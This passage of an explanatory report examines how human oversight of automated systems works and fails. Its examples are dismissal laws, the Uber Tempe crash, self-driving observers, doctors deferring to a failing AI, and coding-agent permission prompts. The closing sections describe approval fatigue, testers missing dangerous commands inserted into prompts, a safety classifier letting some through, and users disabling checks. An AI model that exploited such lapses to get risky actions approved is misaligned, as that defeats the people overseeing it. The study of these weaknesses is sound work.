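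The Act also made automation easier by letting British companies take most significant decisions without any human, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or trade-union membership. Employers therefore have less reason to keep a reviewer just for show. But workers may get a human review only if they complain, and many may not, just as most patients never appeal when their insurers refuse to pay.

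Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, monitoring and dismissing workers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

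These duties would have allowed a reviewer at Uber to reject a fraud alert, but would not have ensured that she ever did. They are not yet in force for workplace systems. A 2026 amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as machinery.

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to the facts of the Uber case. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, note that the directive's best-known provision presumes platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. They also report that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber drivers to be independent contractors. The directive's main rules on automated decisions would still protect such drivers, because those rules also cover the self-employed.

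Under those rules, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if he asks for a review, reply within two weeks. A platform that wanted to suspend a suspected fraudster immediately would need someone on duty to decide. Waiting for that decision could let some fraud continue longer, harming passengers and honest drivers.

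The directive also protects the reviewers. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these people for doing that job. Such a rule would have helped the case managers at naviHealth, who risked their jobs by asking for more days of care. But the directive applies only to digital labour platforms, so it would not cover supervisors in an ordinary warehouse. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the protection will depend on how they do so.

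### California's SB 947

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full text. The law's definition of such a system covers software that uses statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, when that output helps make or replaces a discretionary decision and materially affects people. It would probably cover a system like Amazon's.

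If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must give a dismissed employee a notice stating that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used.

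The reviewer may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, examples of the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But she may also rely on the data the system used to produce its output. If a worker's scanner breaks and the system flags him for 60 idle minutes, the reviewer can open the log, find the same 60 minutes and corroborate the flag. To learn about the scanner, she would have to ask him or his supervisor.

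Checking the original data can reveal a miscalculation or a record that belongs to someone else. But suppose 20 of every 100 flags are wrong, five because of miscalculation and 15 because the data lack some vital fact. A perfect check of the data would catch only the five. Of the remaining 95 dismissals, 15 would still be mistaken, so the error rate would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

Some employers' lawyers advise doing more than this minimum. CDF Labor Law (2026) told employers that a manager or HR person "will need to review" evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That would be a much better review, but the bill says only that the reviewer may use these materials.

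An April 2026 analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill, which would have required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation whenever an employer used a system to assist in a dismissal. By June, the bill still required an independent investigation, but only if the employer relied primarily on the system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final text requires corroboration instead.

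According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages under the bill and replaced "worker" with "employee". The June version had expressly protected independent contractors and regulated "deactivation", the term platforms use for closing an account. California treats most ride-hailing drivers as contractors, so drivers like the four Uber drivers would probably have no protection under the final law.

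The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. Once they show that an employer used an automated system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the employer holds the records, as Uber did. But the sentence that shifts the burden mentions deactivation, while the duties concern termination, so an employer that had fired someone could argue that the burden did not shift. A court may well treat the mismatch as a drafting error.

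The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a genuine review costs an employer $100 of a manager's time and the chance of a penalty is p, skipping the review is cheaper whenever

500·p < 100,

that is, whenever the chance is below 20%. This understates the risk somewhat, because one dismissal may involve several violations and the authorities can also seek damages, including punitive damages. Even so, the deterrent depends heavily on how many cases they pursue, and they may not hear about a dismissal unless the employee complains.

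### What employers object to

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed the bill in June. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition argued that the bill regulated even low-risk systems at businesses of every size, and that any misstep could lead to expensive litigation. The coalition also feared that the bill would make it harder to develop tools that can help reduce bias in decisions. Uber and Lyft also registered opposition.

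The amendments addressed part of this. Individual employees can no longer sue small firms under the bill, and a firm that uses a score as one minor factor in a dismissal does not have to corroborate the score. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because it required notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted the use of customer ratings. SB 947 requires a notice only after a decision and does not ban ratings.

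Requiring human review does not guarantee a fairer result, because reviewers can be biased. A warehouse supervisor who can cancel terminations may save her friends as well as a worker whose scanner broke. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, and the Chinese loan officers did worse with borrowers from their own hometown. SB 947 limits this danger by requiring the reviewer to have evidence to confirm a dismissal, but she can still look harder for errors in some workers' files than in others.

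Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, called it unrealistic to jump through "10 hoops" for each tool, in a remark that SmarterArticles quotes from The Guardian. How much work corroboration takes depends on what the reviewer does. Checking a flag only against the data that produced it takes little time but has little benefit. Interviewing the worker takes longer, but losing a job is serious enough to justify an hour of a manager's time, and an employer that dismisses hundreds of people a year can spread the cost of a good procedure across those cases.

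### What the laws leave open

The four questions about a worker's control concern her information, her time, her freedom to refuse and her effect on outcomes, and the laws cover some of them more fully than others.

| Law | Information beyond the system's output | Time | Refusal without penalty | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Guidelines call for a review of all relevant data | No minimum | Reviewer needs authority to change the decision but has no special protection | A company may have to prove it, as Uber did |
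| UK Act of 2025 | Guidance calls for additional factors | No minimum | Guidance calls for authority to disagree | Under the guidance, routine agreement can count against a company |
| EU AI Act | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output | No minimum, though employers must provide support | Authority to override, with no special protection | No test |
| Platform Work Directive | Reviewer needs competence and training | Enough staff, but no minimum per case | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other penalties | Platforms must evaluate the impact of automated decisions at least every two years |
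| SB 947 | The system's own data can be enough | No minimum | No explicit protection for the reviewer | Employer may have to prove it followed the procedure |

The Platform Work Directive most clearly protects a reviewer's freedom to refuse to corroborate a flag. SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under the bill or assist in its enforcement. A reviewer whose employer punished her for refusing might argue that she had assisted in enforcement, but the retaliation provision does not mention reviewers. Under the other laws, an employer could give her full authority to disagree and still rate her on how many cases she closed.

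The effect of review on outcomes is harder to regulate, because an employer can comply with a procedure without knowing whether it works. The Amsterdam court came closest to testing this effect when it looked for cases in which a conversation had determined whether a driver was dismissed. A few such cases would have shown only that the reviewers sometimes affected the outcome. None of the five laws requires an employer to publish its override rate or to find out how many wrong dismissals its reviewers catch.

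The largest gap is review time, and too little of it undermines the other protections. A reviewer with access to every file and no fear of her boss still cannot form a judgement in a few seconds. The directive requires enough staff, which may help if national authorities enforce it. In California, an employer could send one manager 300 dismissals to corroborate in a four-hour afternoon, leaving her 48 seconds for each. If she matched each flag to the data behind it in that time, the employer could argue that she had done everything SB 947 requires.

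## Operators and observers in self-driving vehicles

A person supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to act. Unlike a manager with 48 seconds to corroborate a dismissal, she can't put the decision aside, because the car keeps moving. Developers have put people in such vehicles for different reasons. Some could stop the vehicle, while others were there mainly to satisfy a business partner, and a passer-by could not have told them apart.

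### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

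The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

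The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set it not to brake during the first second of an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also capped the braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

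The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

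Uber required the operator to watch the road, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could have disengaged the system at once by braking, steering or accelerating. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

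Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and assigned both jobs to one person. Uber said this allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard, because a second person can spot a hazard and also reminds the first of her duties.

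Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, since Uber usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation.

### Who took the blame

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

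Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Under Elish's definition, this can happen by accident or by intention. The columnist John Naughton, on his blog Memex, applied the term to the safety driver in the Uber car, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane. In his summary, people in this position may be wrongly blamed for a system whose behaviour they had little control over.

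Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. Uber's engineers chose to delay the car's braking, and its managers removed the second operator. The woman in the driver's seat had no say in either decision, but she was the only person to face criminal charges.

The objection is that she had a real duty and real power to carry it out. Uber had trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, partly by driving them towards motorised dummies on a closed course. Its rules banned phones. The doctors at Cigna who signed denials in batches never saw a file, whereas this operator had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal under her foot. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. (By regulation, the NTSB does not assign blame, so its "probable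 cause" is not a legal verdict.)

The objection shows that she was at fault for not watching the road, but not that she alone was at fault. Uber controlled how much harm would follow if an operator looked away. A company that relies on one person's attention for hours at a time should expect lapses, and Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore fairly describes how the blame fell, but it doesn't describe her job well. Her role was more than nominal, because a more attentive person in the same seat would probably have changed the outcome. A purer case would be an operator who could not see the hazard and whose only warning was the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

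### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. But people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not stay attentive to this kind of task for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the practice they need to take over. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task is harder than when they did it every day.

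The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. On the first loop that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Nothing went wrong, and an operator whose lapses have no consequences has less and less reason to think them dangerous. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency" and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

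Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not fully explain the crash. The phone had begun streaming before the car reached a public road, so the operator's attention did not simply fade during the trip. Lack of practice also seems to have mattered little. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The final alert gave her only 0.2 seconds.

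Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once every 100 hours and the operator catches 95% of these errors, so that one gets past her every 2,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 1,000 hours, but the operator gets bored and catches only half. One error still gets past her every 2,000 hours. People in Aghion and Tirole's model also check a reliable subordinate less, but they do so because checking is no longer worth the effort, whereas Bainbridge's operator may want to keep checking and be unable to.

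After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It installed a camera system that sent an alert when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. These measures helped operators pay attention, and other changes made the car less dependent on their attention. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped delaying its own. It also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to remember where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

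### Aurora's observer

Uber's operator was there to stop the car. A company may also put someone in a vehicle who reassures other people by being there but is not supposed to touch the controls. Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks, appears to have done this in Texas.

Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, though some trips had an observer in the back. On 16 May its chief executive, Urmson, announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. According to his *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because its vehicles contained certain prototype parts. Urmson wrote that safety did not require the change and that the observer "will not operate the vehicle."

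Reports differed on whether the observer could intervene. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to do so if needed. *Aurora to put human back in driver’s seat*, in the trucking magazine Land Line, reported that Aurora did not immediately answer when asked whether the observer held a commercial driving licence and could take control. The company's clearest statement is in Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026), where a spokesperson says observers "could be in any seat" because they do not interact with the truck while it is driving itself. This suggests that observers were not expected to brake, since they would need to sit near the pedal to do that. But the statement covers only what observers were supposed to do, not what would have happened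 if one had grabbed the wheel.

If Aurora's account is right, the observer was an odd answer to PACCAR's concern, because a person who does not touch the controls cannot make up for a faulty part. PACCAR may have expected the observer to act in an emergency, or it may have wanted to avoid publicity about an empty seat in a truck with unfinished components, but it declined to comment.

The observer did have some practical uses. Federal rules require the driver of a truck that stops on the shoulder to set out warning devices, such as triangles. For trucks with nobody on board, Aurora had planned to send another truck with a passenger who could set them out. With an observer in every cab, the second truck was no longer necessary. Aurora also said observers monitored the trip and could help if the truck broke down.

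The observer's role was also not nominal in the strict sense, because Aurora gave her no formal responsibility for the driving. Urmson wrote that the automated system would be "fully responsible for all driving tasks." This arrangement is fairer to the observer than holding her responsible for a truck she is not allowed to steer. Still, after a serious crash, many people would have asked what the person behind the wheel was doing.

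An observer who is there only to reassure people can also make a vehicle more dangerous if engineers or managers mistake her for a safeguard. Uber was willing to delay its car's braking partly because it counted on the operator to step in. It was wrong to rely on one person's attention, but the operator could at least brake. An observer who could not intervene would have provided no backup.

In July 2026, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, made by International, with nobody behind the wheel. A member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips, but Aurora says this person does not supervise the driving. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported at the launch that PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved running without an observer, so observers may well have stayed in trucks from those makers. By late October, according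 to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, federal regulators had agreed to let self-driving trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead of warning triangles, which had to be placed by hand and were one of the few reasons a person was still needed on board.

The observer's presence satisfied the truck maker, but investors had wanted the observer gone. They saw it as a sign that the truck could not yet operate without a person on board. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by FreightWaves called the empty cab "the final significant milestone" in proving that the technology was ready to sell.

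### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, each car carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that monitors were supposed to intervene when needed. Their duty was much like that of Uber's operator, but they were in a worse position to perform it because a front passenger has no pedals. How fast a monitor could stop the car depended on what other controls Tesla had provided and whether those controls overrode the software.

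A person monitoring a self-driving car needs a control that works and enough time to use it between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment when stopping would help. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a reported software lock that makes the robotaxi ignore a passenger who pulls on the steering wheel. The lock is sensible protection against a drunk or malicious rider, but it shows that a person can hold the wheel without controlling the car.

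In January 2026 Tesla began offering rides in a small number of cars without a monitor, while the rest of the fleet kept theirs. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, without monitors.

A robotaxi with an empty front seat may still have a human supervisor. In January, people in Austin noticed cars following Tesla robotaxis that had no monitor on board. BGR mentions claims that Tesla had moved the monitors into the following cars, where they might still be able to intervene, but nobody had officially confirmed what the cars were for. One observer guessed that Tesla was using them to validate the system. If the people in them could stop a robotaxi, they were doing the kind of hidden work that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call faux automation, and had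 more control over the ride than an Aurora observer behind the wheel.

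## Clinicians and software developers who check AI output

Doctors who use a diagnostic AI and programmers who review AI-written code can usually examine the patient or read the code themselves, and they are free to disagree with the AI. By contrast, the monitor in the front passenger seat of a Tesla robotaxi had no pedals, and the doctors who signed Cigna's denials had no file in front of them. Even workers with this freedom can gradually lose control if they come to doubt their own judgement, lose practice or stop reading closely.

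### Doctors who deferred to a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI they rely on starts to fail. They call all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still working under supervision. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each, and could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

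Participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten cases to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have given 50%. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases and there were two possible answers, so participants overrode its wrong answers only 58% of the time.

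In the first block the participants scored 81%, worse than the AI, so they must have rejected about 10% to 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than doctors who judged the same recordings without it.

That comparison comes from the half of the participants who had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing. It is meant to get people to form their own view first and treat the AI's answer as a second opinion. The technique did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the people who had judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for the others. Their first judgements were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so some of them changed a right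 answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's recommendation.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own first judgements fell before their trust in the AI did. A doctor who has read that an AI is 96% accurate has a reason to think she is the one who is wrong when they disagree.

When a doctor and an AI disagree about a single case, the doctor may be right to think that the AI is probably correct. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the doctor is wrong in 0.96 × 0.2, or 19.2%, of cases, while the opposite happens in 0.04 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The AI is therefore right in six of every seven disagreements. But the doctor should disagree with this AI in only about two of every ten cases. If the AI were always wrong,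 they would disagree in about eight of every ten. A doctor who considers each patient separately can easily miss this failure, because it shows up in the number of disagreements.

Most participants did not notice that the AI had got worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, may be better placed to detect such a failure than a doctor under time pressure.

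A real malfunction would probably be less drastic and harder to notice, but a doctor on a ward would also have the patient's other symptoms to go on. Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed, but it was probably not the main cause because the accuracy of the first judgements held steady. That steadiness also suggests that the mismatched pictures did little harm by themselves, since the participants who judged first saw the pictures before the AI's answer.

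Training does not reliably prevent this kind of deference. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

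AI advice can help doctors make better diagnoses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI assistance included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those without it. But this gain doesn't show who controlled the diagnosis, because doctors would have improved whether they weighed the AI's suggestions against their own views or copied them.

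### Losing practice

The heart-sound experiment was too short for deskilling, which happens over months or years as workers lose an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year with software that plans radiation treatment. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. The software, given the pseudonym RadPlan, drafts a plan that clinicians can review and adjust.

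The study involved 42 people at a North American hospital system with five sites. They included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. Ehsan and colleagues held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants described their thinking aloud.

With RadPlan, planning became 15% faster, the plans improved, and clinicians reported more confidence. After a few months, however, some made remarks such as "My intuition is rusting." One admitted to approving plans too quickly, and another to accepting suggestions without knowing why the software had made them. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust". Clinicians also worried about becoming "bystanders in their own practice."

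Someone who builds a plan from scratch has to work out which organ forces a compromise and how large that compromise should be, but someone who adjusts a finished draft can often skip this. She can still reject the draft, but that right is less useful to her if she can no longer tell what a better plan would look like. Her real authority can therefore decline with her skill, even if her time, access to the file and standing with her boss stay the same.

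The evidence for intuition rust is mostly what clinicians said about themselves. People can mistake an unfamiliar routine for a lost skill, or lose a skill without noticing. Interviews and think-aloud sessions cannot measure how much worse clinicians would plan without the software. That would be hard to measure by any method, because five plans may all be acceptable for one patient.

When participants raised these worries, the researchers added a display that recorded who had changed a plan, when and why. Only clinicians could see the names, and the hospital could not use the records to measure performance. A reviewer could now see her colleagues' reasons, which RadPlan had not generated. Ehsan and colleagues report that the display helped with part of the problem.

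Colonoscopy allows a firmer measure of skill, because records show how often a doctor finds an adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at several centres before and after AI became routine there. Doctors found adenomas less often in the later group.

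A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a loss of skill from other changes over the same months. The patients may have been different. Suppose 30% of patients have an adenoma and doctors working without AI find 90% of them, which gives a detection rate of 27%. The doctors then start using AI for the half of their patients who seem most at risk. If only 20% of the remaining patients have an adenoma, the detection rate without AI falls to 18%, although the doctors are as skilled as before. A heavier workload or a change of staff could also lower the rate.

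*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that findings like this justify monitoring but do not establish how common, large or lasting the harm is. It notes that AI raised detection in colonoscopy while doctors were using it. A patient may therefore be better off with a less skilled doctor using a working AI than with a more skilled doctor working alone. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor has to notice.

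### What a coding agent asks a person to approve

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, then edits files and runs commands to complete it. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the original default settings, the agent asked for approval before writing any file or running any shell command (a text instruction to the operating system).

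For example, a developer asks the agent to find out why a login page rejects valid passwords. The agent reads the code, proposes an edit to one file and waits for her to click "approve". It then asks to run the tests. One fails, so it asks in turn to edit a second file, rerun the tests, install a missing package and delete a folder of temporary files. If the agent has the folder's location wrong, the last command could destroy her work, but the request appears in the same kind of box as the previous five, and she can approve it with the same click.

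When the agent has finished, the developer usually submits the code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or block before it becomes part of the product. This second check covers the code, whereas the permission prompts cover what the agent does to the developer's computer and the systems it can reach. A developer may be careless about one check and strict about the other.

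### How approval fatigue arises

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. If a developer gets 200 requests a day from an AI agent and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, she will spend 50 minutes a day on them. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous, she will meet one about every ten working days. All the others are what she expected, so she learns to see reading them as a waste of time. The safer the agent becomes, the more firmly she learns this, much as Bainbridge warned about operators of reliable machines.

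Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* treats the 93% figure as an admission that the person is not working as a safeguard. Neither a high approval rate nor a low override rate can prove that by itself.

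Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI system that screens an AI agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

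Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed the command about five times in six. Many may never have read the prompts, or may not have recognised the danger.

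The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have hurt them, so people protecting their own projects may do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the experiment to argue for auto mode, a product feature in which the classifier replaces most of the prompts.

Keeping the testers as a backup to the classifier would have achieved little, because they had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. However, a person who sees one unusual request a day may read it far more carefully than one who sees 200 routine ones, and the experiment did not test this.

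Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. For users who keep that setting, software now has the formal authority to approve most actions as well as the real authority. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

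In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to finish her own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time she also gets less practice at the kind of work she is supposed to judge.

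Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could reinforce the agents' mistakes, since developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and better displays of what an agent has done, and employers to rotate reviewers and help them keep their skills.

This position paper draws on other people's research and presents no new experiment. Some of that research comes from aviation and other fields where operators worked with very different machines. There is direct evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but the claim that supervising coding agents causes a lasting loss of skill rests more on analogy and on developers' own reports.

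### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests (changes that had become part of the product) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

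Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output by about half.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

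Reviewers did more careful work in total, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. But the number that went through without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled.

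For most of this time, reviewers kept their right to block a change. The company did not tell them to read less, but it set a target that rewarded merged changes, gave developers tools to produce more of them, and left reviewers to cope with the volume. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior loses real authority in the same way. Late in the period, the company began to route some pull requests through automated review and approval, which openly took those decisions away from people.

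The loss of attention came from the growing volume of pull requests as a whole, not from reviewers neglecting AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those with the AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. The labeled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer between the first human review and a merge.

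### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence about code quality because good code under strict review and bad code under lax review can both produce a high rate, and the review had changed at the same time as the code.

The small decline may still matter, because the share of changes nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have used their authority to reject some of these changes, and others may be an agent's attempts that the author abandoned before anyone else looked at them, but the merge rate does not distinguish between the two.

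Reverts are better evidence because a revert undoes an earlier change, usually one that broke something. If weak review lets more faulty code through, reverts should become more common, but their share of all pull requests declined slightly. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the days after an AI-written change and found no unusual increase. They conclude that the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

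A slower decline might not show up in either measure. For example, 50 of every 1,000 changes might contain a fault, and ten of these might cause such obvious trouble that developers revert them within days. If weaker review let through another 30 faults that took months to surface, the number of faults would rise by 60% but the revert rate would stay at 1%. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

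Even if quality held up completely, that would not show that human reviewers were still in control. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the agents may have made fewer. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts, in which case the company lost little protection against them when people stopped commenting. But review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and if nobody understands a program, the revert rate won't show it until someone has to change the code.

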